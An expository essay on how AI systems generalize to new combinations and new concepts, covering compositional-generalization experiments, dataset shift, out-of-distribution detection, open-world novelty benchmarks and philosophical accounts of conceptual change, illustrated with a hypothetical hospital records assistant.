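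Someone who has learned to find the shortest way around New York can do the same in Paris with a map, as *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving* puts it. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small language model can transfer this skill from one map to another. They trained it on random walks through several grid maps, then on shortest paths in one of them, and then asked for shortest paths in the others. It succeeded more than 90% of the time. The random walks had covered the test maps too, so the model had already learned which places were next to each other, and only the task of finding shortest paths on those maps was new.

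The model did badly on routes longer than those it had trained on. It succeeded on 77% of routes with 21 to 30 steps, just beyond the training length, and on 53% of those with 31 to 40. To test whether this was only because longer routes contain more places to go wrong, Tong and colleagues cut each route into two halves of a length the model had practised. It solved both halves for 85% of the shorter routes and 80% of the longer ones. But among routes where it could solve both halves separately, its success on the whole route fell from 81% to 59%, so the main problem was joining parts it could already handle.

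When routes of 32 or 34 steps made up only about 1% of the training data, success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90%. Neither reinforcement learning nor sampling ten answers and keeping the shortest removed the weakness. But the model had to write the whole route without any intermediate reasoning, and a system that can run a search program would not have this difficulty.

Tong and colleagues found that the share of the map's places included in training set the ceiling on success, and that pairing each start with more than a few destinations added little. The apparent conflict with the image experiments over what to put in the training data probably arises because their model already knew the places from the random walks, while the image networks had to learn what colour and shape are from the pairs themselves. In a check on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B went from 70% to 82% in one category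 when the training questions used as many different sets of operations as possible, but reached only 74% with more questions on fewer sets.

### Which rules survive recombination

Even with the parts neatly separated, some rules do not carry over to new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analyse kernel models, which keep a fixed representation of the input and learn only how much weight to give each element of it. They assume that two inputs are more similar the more components they share. When such a model meets a pair it has not seen, its answer always has the form

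$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2),$$

one number for each component, added together. The model can memorize any training pairs, because it can also give each seen pair a number of its own, but an unseen pair has no such number.

Adding two quantities obviously fits this form. Judging whether two things belong to the same group does not. Suppose A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and the right answer is 1 for "same" and −1 for "different". If the model has seen none of the four pairs below, then

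$$f(A,C) + f(D,F) = f_1(A) + f_2(C) + f_1(D) + f_2(F) = f(A,F) + f(D,C).$$

The left side should be 2 and the right side −2, so no choice of numbers works. Checking whether the person who signed a consent form is the person in the record is also a same-or-different judgement. A model of this kind could learn this judgement for every pair of names in its training data and still be unable to extend it to new pairs.

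A rule that fits the form can still come out distorted. Take the whole numbers from −4 to 4, and train a model on the sums of all pairs that include a zero. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that its answers to the other pairs are too small by a constant factor

$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S},$$

where $p$ is how many of the numbers it saw in every pairing and $S$ measures how strongly it represents single components as opposed to whole pairs. With $p = 1$ and $S = 0.4$, the factor is two thirds, so the model answers 4.67 for 3 + 4. With three fully paired numbers it answers 6. Part of what it learned about the training pairs went into memorizing them as pairs, and that part is missing on new ones.

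Image networks trained in the ordinary way showed the same shrinkage. They also did worse than chance on one task in which a context signal decides which of two features matters. In training, the context alone predicted two thirds of the answers, and the networks seem to have relied on it. The theory doesn't cover large language models, and Lippl and Stachenfeld expect that other ways of learning could escape its limits. Still, it shows that compositional tasks vary widely in difficulty, so success on one is weak evidence of success on another.

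### When the unseen combination was not unseen

All these experiments control what the network is trained on, which is much harder to do with a language model. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses the term "combination leakage" for the possibility that the test combinations appeared in a model's pretraining data. The hospital can keep proxies who phone from abroad out of its own training examples, but the base model's pretraining data may include court cases and nursing forum posts about such proxies, so a correct answer could be recalled from there.

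Not every combination has leaked, though. Uselis and colleagues found that most possible adjective-noun pairs never occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Ordinary combinations are much more likely to have leaked than odd ones, but an evaluator usually can't tell which have leaked without searching the pretraining data.

Xu and colleagues propose showing the model every combination, instead of hiding some, and asking for a program that reproduces them all. Each input is a string of four letters with two options per letter, which gives 16 possible strings. Each output is a grid of 16 cells, and each letter controls four of them. A program that uses this structure needs eight entries, one for each option of each letter. A program can also reproduce the examples by listing all 16 grids. The score runs from 0 for such a list to 100 for the most compact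 correct program, with a penalty for errors.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 when each letter controlled one row of the grid, but only 0.7 when the four cells were scattered at random. Its programs for the scattered cells made almost no errors, but they reproduced the grids mostly by listing them. Someone who checked only the outputs would have rated the two sets of programs about equally. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

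This removes the need for unseen combinations, but earlier training may still affect the result. The scattered arrangement has an equally compact solution, so the row-by-row one may have been easiest because programs that fill a grid that way are common. The method also measures whether a model can state a rule, so for the hospital assistant it would test comprehension more than behaviour.

### When a combination adds something

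A combination can be very unusual and still not count as new, because it needs no new concept. For example, a proxy might call in Welsh, on a bad line, about a patient whose records come from a hospital that has since closed. There may be no training example like this, but the assistant still has to find out whether the caller has authority and whether the patient consents, and "authority" and "consent" mean what they always did.

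Pushed further, this argument proves too much, because the description of the shared implant also uses only old words, and some people hold that every new idea is a recombination of old ones. Whether a case is "only" a recombination depends on what one counts as the parts. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* that work on compositional generalization often assumes that someone has supplied these parts, or primitives, in advance. SCAN's grammar supplies them, but nobody has written a grammar for hospital requests.

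Some combinations have properties that none of their parts has. For example, an assistant might send a research group a table of diagnoses with birth dates and postcodes but no names, and later send the same group a mailing list with names, birth dates and postcodes. Neither file reveals a named person's diagnosis, but together they do. An assistant that judges each file separately would approve both. Recognizing the problem still doesn't require a new concept, because "reveals a named person's diagnosis" is a familiar one and anyone who compares the files can see that it applies.

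A combination of familiar concepts is conceptually new if the concepts and rules from training don't determine what the parts amount to together. Having a new property isn't enough. Fu and Liu's third condition is that every rule needed in the test also occurs in training. Of their conditions, this is the one that can fail without anyone noticing, because a list of familiar parts looks complete even when a rule is missing.

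Case D combines two patients, one record, one signature and one objection, and the assistant may have met each of these before. Its training lacks a rule for who decides about a record that belongs inseparably to two people. Joint bank accounts are an ambiguous precedent, since some let either holder withdraw money and others require both to sign. If the hospital had trained the assistant on notes from couples therapy, which it releases only when both partners agree, case D would be much closer to case B.

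A good score on combinations like case B would suggest that the assistant can apply the consent rule in settings it hasn't practised and, if leakage is unlikely, that it isn't just looking up remembered cases. A bad score would be a reason to distrust it on case D as well, which also combines several circumstances. But a good score doesn't show which rule the assistant is applying. The form-checking assistant would also score well, and the better it is at recombining familiar features, the more reliably it will release the implant's log.

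## What happens when a category changes its meaning or a new one appears?

In SCAN, every word, including "jump", means the same in the test as in training. The hospital assistant's categories won't always stay the same. A new law might invalidate spoken consent, so the assistant should refuse a request it used to grant correctly. Or a disease might appear that has no code in the hospital's records.

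Statisticians classify such changes by looking at the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$, which factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the usual definitions of three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same, so the model gets a different mix of inputs, but the correct answer for each input doesn't change. In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same, so some answers become more common, but the inputs with each answer look the same. In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes but $P(X)$ stays the same, so the mix of inputs doesn't change, but some inputs now have a different correct answer.

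Suppose the assistant has learned to release records when there is written or spoken consent and to refuse otherwise. Each column below describes 1,000 requests and the correct response to them.

| Consent | Training | A new phone line opens (covariate shift) | A law requires written consent (concept shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 500, release | 200, release | 500, release |
| Spoken | 300, release | 600, release | 300, refuse |
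| None | 200, refuse | 200, refuse | 200, refuse |
| Assistant's accuracy | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Covariate shift is harmless here only because the assistant was equally good at every kind of request. If it had got 10% of the spoken requests wrong, its accuracy would have dropped from 97% to 94% when they became more common. The drop can be much larger when the model never trained on the new kind of input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons.

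Label shift is typical of epidemics. Suppose 80% of people with a disease cough, and so do 10% of people without it. If one person in a hundred has the disease, about 7% of the people who cough have it. If one in three has it, that share rises to 80%. The best guess about someone who coughs has changed, although the disease's symptoms are the same.

Concept shift is the hardest of the three for a learning system. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions the extreme case, in which every label flips while the inputs stay the same and a perfect model becomes wrong about everything. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the learning procedure cannot prepare a model for arbitrary changes of this kind. Someone has to give the model information about the change, such as new labelled examples. For a language model, a sentence about the new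 law in its instructions might be enough.

A concept shift can occur without a new concept. The assistant already knows what written and spoken consent are, and the law only changes which of them counts. The shared memory implant isn't a concept shift, because the definition compares the correct answers for the same input before and after the change. No request about such an implant occurred in training, so $P(X)$ was zero there and $P(Y \mid X)$ was undefined. You could call it a covariate shift, but this assumes that the correct answer existed all along.

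### A class that was missing from training

Sometimes the correct answer changes to a category that didn't exist before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain cloudy patches on chest X-rays, which a doctor might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. A classifier trained in 2019 couldn't give the COVID-19 label because it had no output for it.

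Image-classification researchers call the arrival of new classes semantic shift. In open-set recognition, a system has to sort images from the classes it knows and reject images from any other class. In category discovery, the system receives unlabelled images, some from unknown classes, and has to sort the unknown ones into sensible groups. If COVID-19 were an unknown class, the system might group the X-rays of COVID-19 patients together, but a person would still have to find out what the patients have in common and decide how to treat them.

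The usual way to detect new classes is to add a detector to a trained classifier. The detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each image and counts the image as familiar if $s(x)$ is at least some threshold $\tau$. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence in its top answer. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives an image 4 points for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The softmax function converts these points into a probability of $e^4/(e^4+e^1) = 0.95$ for "cat", so with a threshold of 0.8 the image counts as familiar. An image with 1.2 points for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog" scores only 0.55 and counts as unfamiliar. Other detectors base the score on distance or density in representation space.

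In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither kind of score measures whether an image belongs to a new class. Low confidence means that the image doesn't clearly match one training class over the others, which also happens with a blurry photo of an ordinary cat. A cat-and-dog classifier can be very confident about an airplane if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A distance-based detector ranked a dog as less familiar than an image from the training classes only 53.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. Cats were the only animals in training, so the network didn't need to learn what distinguishes them from dogs.

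Some of the error is avoidable in principle. Using only the directions in representation space that best separated a particular set of new images from the old ones raised the detector's score by over ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection worse on others, so you would have to know what is new before you could choose them.

### New meaning or new appearance

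Tests of these detectors often fail to separate new classes from changes in appearance, because pictures of new classes tend to come from a new source and so look different too. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate the two. They used classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and took new classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection made in the same way. The resulting test set has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

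Deciding which classes were new took a lot of work. Some older test sets counted "pastry dough" as new even though the classifier already knew "dough". Violas are new to a classifier that knows violins, but people can hardly tell the two apart in photos. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate dogs from vehicles, which would make a cat something new, or animals from vehicles, which would make a cat another example of a category it knows. Yang and colleagues can't have known which distinction each classifier had learned, so they removed the ambiguous classes, including all organisms, and spent 26 hours selecting and checking the rest by hand.

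They then tried nine detectors on 13 networks. The simple confidence score ranked an image from a familiar class above one from a new class 79.8% of the time, and the best of the newer detectors reached 80.7%. On an earlier test set, where the new classes also came from a different source, the best newer detector beat the simple score by 5.5 points. Most of that advantage apparently came from the change of source.

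The results were worse when the familiar classes looked unusual. Given a sketch from a familiar class and a photo from a new one, one distance-based detector scored the sketch as more unusual about 74% of the time. Even the simple score did so slightly more than half the time. After an image of an ostrich was zoomed in, the classifier still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, but one detector went from scoring it as more familiar than 99% of the images from new classes to only 62%. Some detectors even responded to blurred images when the network had random weights and had never learned any class.

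These detectors mostly respond to appearance. For the hospital, they would be good at noticing that a form has a new layout but much worse at noticing that a record belongs to two people. The networks in this study learned only from ImageNet, and a model with broader training might have more useful features. But Li, Lu and colleagues found that scaling up the model and the data doesn't fix the basic problem, which is that these scores don't measure whether something is new.

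### Strange inputs that a model handles well

Even a detector that responded to the right differences wouldn't necessarily identify the cases a model gets wrong. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues tested this with radar images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). They trained networks to recognize ten kinds of target in simulated images, with so much random noise added that the targets were hard to see. They hoped the noise would make the networks ignore the background and work on real images.

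Their detector runs the noisy reference images through the network and scales each set of activations to the same length. It then measures the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbour and sets a threshold that 99% of these distances fall within. If a test image is farther than this threshold from every reference image, the detector flags it as an outlier. The table gives the range over four networks that the researchers examined closely.

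| Test images | Outliers | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector rated the clean simulated images as far more unusual than the real ones, but the networks classified the simulated images more accurately. On the steeper angle, the network with the most outliers was also the most accurate, though that set had only 114 images. The flags were somewhat informative for real images from similar angles, where all four networks were 11 to 24 percentage points more accurate on the images that the detector hadn't flagged.

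So an outlier score might help an evaluator decide which of two real radar images to check first, but it can't show whether a new kind of image is safe to leave to the model. The same is presumably true of alignment, as with the new insulin pump's log.

### Whether language models notice

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can write that a request doesn't fit the usual categories. Tests of how often models do this without a hint would be useful, but they seem to be rare. Most related work tests whether a model can use a new concept once someone has explained it. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on ten invented expressions, such as "to teleport Odysseus", that were defined in the prompt. GPT-4o correctly interpreted new uses of all ten. In one example, a teacher accused students of trying to teleport Odysseus by having AI summarize a novel, and GPT-4o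 correctly took this to mean that their shortcut missed the point of reading it. But the prompt had already pointed out that the expression was new. The assistant would get no such warning about the implant's log, which arrives as a medical record with a signed release.

It is also hard to establish that a concept is new to a language model. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), researchers removed concepts such as "zebra" and "volcano" from the data used to train models on images and text together. The language part of one such model still recognized the missing concepts when asked about them, because it had learned them from text. The researchers also had to filter out the words "tooth brush" and "volcanic", since the image filter sometimes missed the pictures, and they warn that other traces may remain.

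### Three places where something can be new

The work on detectors treats novelty as a property of the input. A separate field, open-world learning, studies agents that have to keep working when their surroundings change, and it has produced more careful definitions. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, distinguish the world, what the agent can observe of it, and the agent's own internal state. Let $E$ be the set of all world states encountered so far, whether or not the agent remembers them. A state $w'$ is a world novelty if

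$$\min_{w \in E} D(w, w') > \delta,$$

which means that it differs by more than a threshold $\delta$ from everything in $E$. The measure of difference $D$ depends on the task, so a change that doesn't matter to the task can count as no difference at all. An observation novelty meets the same condition with a measure that compares only what the agent's sensors report. An agent novelty is an observation that the agent can't match to any state it knows, or that it explicitly marks as new.

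One of these can occur without the others. If the hospital's software displays the implant's log as an ordinary one-patient file, the novelty is imperceptible to the assistant. If the log lists both people and the assistant still treats it as ordinary, Boult and colleagues would call the novelty ignored. A scanning error that makes an ordinary form look bizarre is a faux novelty. Better training might help with an ignored novelty, but no training would make the assistant notice something the software doesn't show it.

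Novelty also differs from harm, which the framework measures as regret. If $\ell(w,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ in state $w$, and $a^*$ is the best action available, the regret is $\ell(w,a) - \ell(w,a^*)$. Boult and colleagues illustrate the difference with CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Reasonable changes to gravity didn't hurt a near-optimal agent, even though it kept using the old value in its predictions. A constant sideways force on the cart did hurt the agent, because the force changed which way it should push.

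### From new objects to new rules

In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) classifies changes by which part of the world they affect. An underwater vehicle might enter a region with different currents (a change in the spatial setting), encounter an unfamiliar kind of kelp (a change in structures), or find that a chemical reaction near a volcanic vent drains its batteries (a change in processes). Constraints can also change, including the laws of nature and the goals and social norms of other agents. Langley suggests that agents will recover more easily from new categories than from new processes.

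Much of this research belonged to SAIL-ON, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020). SAIL-ON defined novelty as a violation of the explicit or implicit assumptions in an agent's model of the outside world. A working group arranged novelties in eight levels, from objects at level one to events at level eight. Level six is "environments" in some versions and "rules" in others, including that of *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023). Higher levels may require more sophisticated models of the world, though each level can contain both easy and hard cases, according to *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023).

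*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of every level of novelty. It uses a version of the video game Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The test combines eight novelties with five physical situations, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig, and is designed so that nobody can solve a game level by avoiding the novelty. The researchers tested 47 people and 11 artificial agents. The pass rates below come from the later part of each series of new game levels, after the players had some practice.

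| Level | What changed | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 80% |
| 2. Agents | A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 73% |
| 3. Actions | An existing updraft gets stronger | 78% | 63% |
| 4. Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 75% |
| 5. Relations | The slingshot is on the other side | 97% | 0% |
| 6. Environments | Gravity points upwards | 92% | 3% |
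| 7. Goals | The updraft pushes down instead | 78% | 54% |
| 8. Events | A storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 29% |

The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they had 40 new levels to practise on, while people had four. The agents that could learn also received a signal when the novelty began. People had to notice it themselves, which they did correctly in 96% of the trials.

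Difficulty doesn't rise steadily with the level, for people or for agents. Moving the slingshot was the easiest change for people and the only one on which every agent failed completely. Gamage and colleagues explain that the adaptive agents aimed with a ready-made planner that assumed the normal arrangement, and the agents couldn't revise it. The 3% under inverted gravity came from an agent that shot at random. Difficulty apparently depended most on whether the change affected an assumption that the agent could revise, and the level is only a rough guide to that. None of the agents was a language model, so the pass rates are weak evidence about current systems, but a language model can also depend on software that it can't change.

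Novelty can even make a task easier. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes an agent that won 76% of its games of Monopoly under the ordinary rules. Its win rate fell to 29% with the hardest group of new classes but rose to 94% with one group of changed attributes.

### Someone already knew the answer

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what counted as success. A picture of a dog still shows a dog if the classifier has no category for it, and a player passes a level of Angry Birds by destroying the pigs, whichever way gravity pulls. SAIL-ON's seventh level concerns the goals of other agents, while the tested agent's goal stays the same. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022) describes a drone in the Amazon rainforest whose mission doesn't change, although its knowledge goes out of date and it has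 to cope with spider webs, fog and attacks by large birds.

The implant's log is different, because it is unclear what the assistant should achieve. Calculating the regret of releasing it requires a loss function that weighs one person's objection against the other's wish to have the record. Boult and colleagues note that only an oracle with access to the true state of the world can compute regret exactly. But an oracle could know every physical fact about the implant and both people's memories and still lack this loss function. A detector could at least pass the log to a person at the hospital, but the hospital might not have an answer either.

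## What makes a concept new?

The shared memory implant is a device that keeps two people's memories in one log. Because ordinary English is enough to describe it, it isn't obvious that it involves a new concept. Psychologists and philosophers of science have faced the same problem with fractions, planets and mental illness, and their answers suggest several ways to decide whether a test case involves a new concept.

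### Changing the rules of a conceptual space

*Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes three ways people come up with new ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people rarely put together, as when Macbeth describes sleep as someone knitting up a torn sleeve. Exploratory creativity finds things nobody has found before within a "conceptual space", a style of thinking with its own rules. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of those rules. For example, the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé had to change the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms to propose that benzene is a ring. His proposal opened up the field of aromatic chemistry.

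A concept can be new in history or new only to the person who has it. A test of an AI system needs a concept that is new to the system, even if the engineers who built the implant have been talking about shared memories for years.

Boden admits that there is no clear boundary between exploration and transformation, because even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before. For example, a hospital that starts accepting fingerprints instead of signatures allows releases that its old rule excluded, but it hasn't acquired a new concept of consent. Boden gives no procedure for judging whether a change is superficial or fundamental.

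### Words that no longer translate

In Ptolemy's astronomy, the sun and the moon were planets and the Earth was not. After Copernicus, the Earth was a planet, the sun was not, and the moon belonged to a new category, "satellite". If you replaced Ptolemy's word for "planet" with the modern one, many of his sentences would be about different objects. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called such pairs of theories incommensurable. Kuhn recalls in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that he and Paul Feyerabend had borrowed the term from mathematics, where two lengths are incommensurable if no unit fits into both a whole number of times, as with the side and the diagonal of a square.

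Kuhn's other well-known example is mass. Newton's mass is always conserved, while Einstein's can be converted into energy. At low speeds physicists measure both in the same way, so someone could use the word for years without noticing the difference. A new concept can therefore go unnoticed under an old word, as it might if the implant's log were called a "medical record."

But historians can explain Ptolemy in modern English, so it is unclear what "untranslatable" means. Wang (2002), in *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, argues that Kuhn's later account depends on an ill-defined notion of untranslatability, and rebuilds it using truth values. In his version, a sentence that is true or false in one scientific language may be neither in another. For example, chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and they could argue about whether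 a jar of air was full of it. A modern chemist can understand the claim that the jar is full of phlogiston and still consider it neither true nor false.

A common objection to Kuhn comes from the causal theory of reference, which holds that the things people apply a word to help fix its meaning. "Gold" referred to the same metal before and after chemists discovered its atomic number, so the old and new theories disagree about the same thing. Kuhn accepted parts of the causal theory in later essays, as McDowell (2025) discusses in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*. The objection is more convincing for "gold" than for "planet", because the set of things called planets also changed.

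### Learning what the old concepts cannot express

Children seem to go through changes like these. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) argues that some of the concepts they learn cannot be expressed with the ones they started with. Infants can track three or four individual objects and estimate larger numbers, but their estimates don't distinguish 10 from 11, so neither ability lets them represent exactly seven.

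Most of the middle-class American children in this research could recite the number words soon after their second birthday, but at first the list meant no more to them than "a, b, c". They learned what "one" means, then some months later "two", then "three" and "four", while treating every higher number as something like "some". It took them about a year and a half to realize that each word in the list stands for one more thing than the word before it, which gave words like "seven" an exact meaning.

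Carey calls this process Quinian bootstrapping. The learner first acquires symbols as placeholders, which have little meaning beyond their relations to each other, and then gives them content through analogies, thought experiments and generalization.

Learning about matter changes old concepts as well as adding new ones. Many children have a single idea of heaviness that mixes weight with density, and they are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. A teacher can challenge this by asking how fifty grains of rice can weigh something if one grain weighs nothing. To understand the answer fully, children have to separate weight from density and unite objects, liquids and air, which they had considered very different, under the concept of matter. Carey argues that the child's original idea of heaviness makes no sense to someone who separates weight from density, so the two systems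 of concepts are incommensurable in Kuhn's sense.

To show that a child has acquired a new system, Carey looks for consistent answers across many tasks. Children who can't yet hand over the right number of objects for a word like "seven" also can't say how many there are after someone adds one to a set of seven. Carey also expects the new system to be hard to learn, and learners to interpret it through their old concepts at first. The form-checking assistant does something similar when it treats the implant's log as an ordinary one-patient file. But difficulty isn't a reliable sign of a new concept. Margolis and Laurence (2011) point out in *Beyond the building blocks model* that people can also learn new basic concepts without bootstrapping.

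### Degrees of conceptual change

The philosopher Paul Thagard treats conceptual change as a matter of degree. Thagard (1990) argues that it involves more than revising beliefs, because the structures that organize concepts can also change. The most important links in these structures are "is a kind of" and "is a part of", which arrange concepts in trees. *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2022) lists the possible changes from least to most radical. The hospital examples below are invented.

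| Change | Example from biology | Possible hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Add an instance | That blob is a whale | This scan is a medical record |
| Add a rule | Whales eat sardines | The other hospital's consent stamp is valid |
| Add a part | Whales have spleens | Every record includes a list of who has read it |
| Add a kind | A dolphin is a kind of whale | An implant's log is a kind of medical record |
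| Add a concept | "Narwhal" | "Shared record" |
| Drop a distinction | Darwin stops separating species from varieties | Stored memories and remembered ones count as the same thing |
| Move a branch | Darwin puts humans among the animals | Implant logs move from "records" to "parts of a person" |
| Change the principle of classification | Darwin classifies by descent instead of form | Records go by whose experiences they contain, not whose name is on the file |

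Thagard argued that standard theories of belief revision can handle only added instances and rules, because the other changes affect the whole structure. Bozdag and De Benedetto built a formal system that revises concepts directly and handles every kind of change except the one in the last row.

A chapter by Thagard and Scott Findlay in Gonzalez's *Conceptual Revolutions* (2011) gives a medical example. The Greeks regarded epilepsy as a visitation from the gods until Hippocrates argued that it was a disorder of the brain. The seizures and even the word could stay the same, but moving epilepsy to another branch of the classification changed what kind of help made sense.

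### Applying the criteria to the hospital

An evaluator could get three criteria from these accounts. By the translation criterion, based on Wang's version of Kuhn, a case is new if a sentence that the decision depends on, such as "the patient has consented", is neither true nor false of it. By the category-tree criterion, a case is new if handling it requires one of the more radical changes on Thagard's list. By the inference criterion, which is closest to Boden and Carey, a case is new if the old concepts and rules don't lead to a decision.

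| Case | Has "the patient" consented? | What changes in the category tree? | Do the old concepts and rules give a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Another hospital | Yes or no | New instances and rules | Yes |
| B. A proxy phones from abroad in an emergency | Yes or no, through the proxy | New instances | Yes |
| C. A million records | Yes or no for each patient | New instances, or perhaps a new kind | Yes |
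| D. The shared implant | Neither, if there must be one patient | Depends on what the hospital decides | No |

The criteria agree on cases A and B. They can disagree on case C, because a hospital that often gets requests for a million records might create a "bulk release" category with its own procedures. That would change the category tree moderately, although the question of consent would mean the same as before. An evaluator who used only the category tree might mistake a test of scale for a test of new concepts.

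Case D is harder to classify. If the evaluator allows paraphrases, "one of the two patients has consented" is true, so the case is not new by the translation criterion. The hospital might add "shared record" under "medical record", or it might decide that the log is part of a person and not a record at all. An evaluator using the category tree can grade the change only after the hospital has chosen. The category tree is therefore useful to historians, who know what was decided, but of little help to someone writing a test beforehand.

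The inference criterion does provide an answer in advance. The assistant learned to help when the patient consents and to refuse when consent is missing. If one patient signed and another objected, it has a reason to help and a reason to refuse. Refusing whenever anyone objects is sensible until a person can look at the case, but as a permanent rule it would let either patient cut the other off from their own medical history. The old concepts may therefore be enough to decide what the assistant should do for now, but not to decide who controls the log.

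However, the inference criterion alone counts too much as new. Suppose an unconscious patient has two proxies who disagree. The hospital's rules may give no answer, but the hospital can add one in its existing vocabulary, such as "the proxy named first decides". Writing a similar rule for the implant is harder. "Everyone in the record must agree" would also cover a patient's family history, which mentions parents and siblings but has never needed their signatures. To limit the rule to the right records, the hospital would have to define what makes a record shared, and its existing vocabulary lacks that distinction.

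### When a new dimension pays for itself

Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, gives a formula for deciding when to add a distinction. The conceptual space here is a set of dimensions, and each experience is a point $u$. The closest that the current space $S$ can come to describing the experience is its projection $\Pi_S u$, and whatever is left over, $u - \Pi_S u$, is the residual. The total cost of describing a set of experiences $D$ is

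$$L(S;D) = \sum_{u \in D} \ell\left(\lVert u - \Pi_S u \rVert^2\right) + \lambda \dim(S),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty that never falls as the residual grows, and $\lambda$ is the price of each dimension. The learner adds a dimension only if this lowers the total. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which favours whichever account makes the model plus its leftover errors shortest.

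The numbers in this example are illustrative. The first coordinate measures how complete the release paperwork is, and the second measures how much of the record is another person's experience. The assistant's current space has only the first dimension. Ordinary requests have a second coordinate of 0, so they leave no residual, however many there are. Two implant logs arrive, at (5, 3) and (4, 4). Let $\lambda = 20$ and let the penalty be the squared residual.

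| Experience | Cost with one dimension | Cost with two dimensions | Add the dimension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first log, (5, 3) | 9 + 20 = 29 | 0 + 40 = 40 | No |
| Both logs | 9 + 16 + 20 = 45 | 0 + 40 = 40 | Yes |

A dimension for the colour of the folder would add 20 to the total without reducing the residuals, since the logs have no residual in that direction. Amornbunchornvej proves in general that an addition unrelated to the residuals never lowers the total. When several directions would help, the best one has the largest sum of squared residuals.

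The formula has a serious drawback for safety. It treats the log of the first shared implant as noise, even though the assistant has to decide what to do with that log too. The formula measures whether a concept is worth having over many cases, not whether a single case needs one. A steeper penalty could make one log enough to justify a new concept, but someone would have to choose that penalty.

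Whether the new dimension is justified also depends on how the experience is encoded, as Amornbunchornvej acknowledges. If we measure the second coordinate in units half as large, the first log becomes (5, 6), and its squared residual of 36 is enough on its own to justify the dimension. If the hospital's software records the log as (5, 0), there is no residual and the learner never has a reason to add the dimension. Imagined experiences also count, so replaying the first log twice in imagination would bring the total squared residual to 27 in the original units and justify the dimension with no new evidence. That may be reasonable if such logs are about to become common, but otherwise the learner is counting the same observation three times.

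Amornbunchornvej offers this as an account of when conceptual growth is justified, and doesn't claim that people or language models work this way. The account covers only growth. The extended space always contains the old one, so every old concept can still be expressed. This fits the way children learn numbers better than the way they learn to separate weight from density, and it doesn't account for Copernicus removing the sun from the list of planets.

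### Is everything a recombination?

Someone could object that no concept is really new, because each recombines smaller parts. Closed shapes and strings of carbon atoms were familiar before anyone combined them into the benzene ring. Even Carey explains exact numbers as a combination of a memorized list and older ways of representing small sets.

*How are scientific concepts birthed?* (2026) develops this idea by reconstructing how Einstein may have arrived at the relativity of time. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had used a quantity called local time, $t' = t - ux/c^2$, which depends on position $x$ and velocity $u$ ($c$ is the speed of light). He regarded it as a mathematical device with no physical meaning. But a light wave calculated with local time matches starlight as astronomers on the moving Earth observe it. If the result is real, the local time used to calculate it can't be wholly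 artificial, and may simply be time. The paper breaks this reasoning into eight steps, each of which follows a fixed rule for attaching labels such as "artificial" and "empirical" to mathematical expressions.

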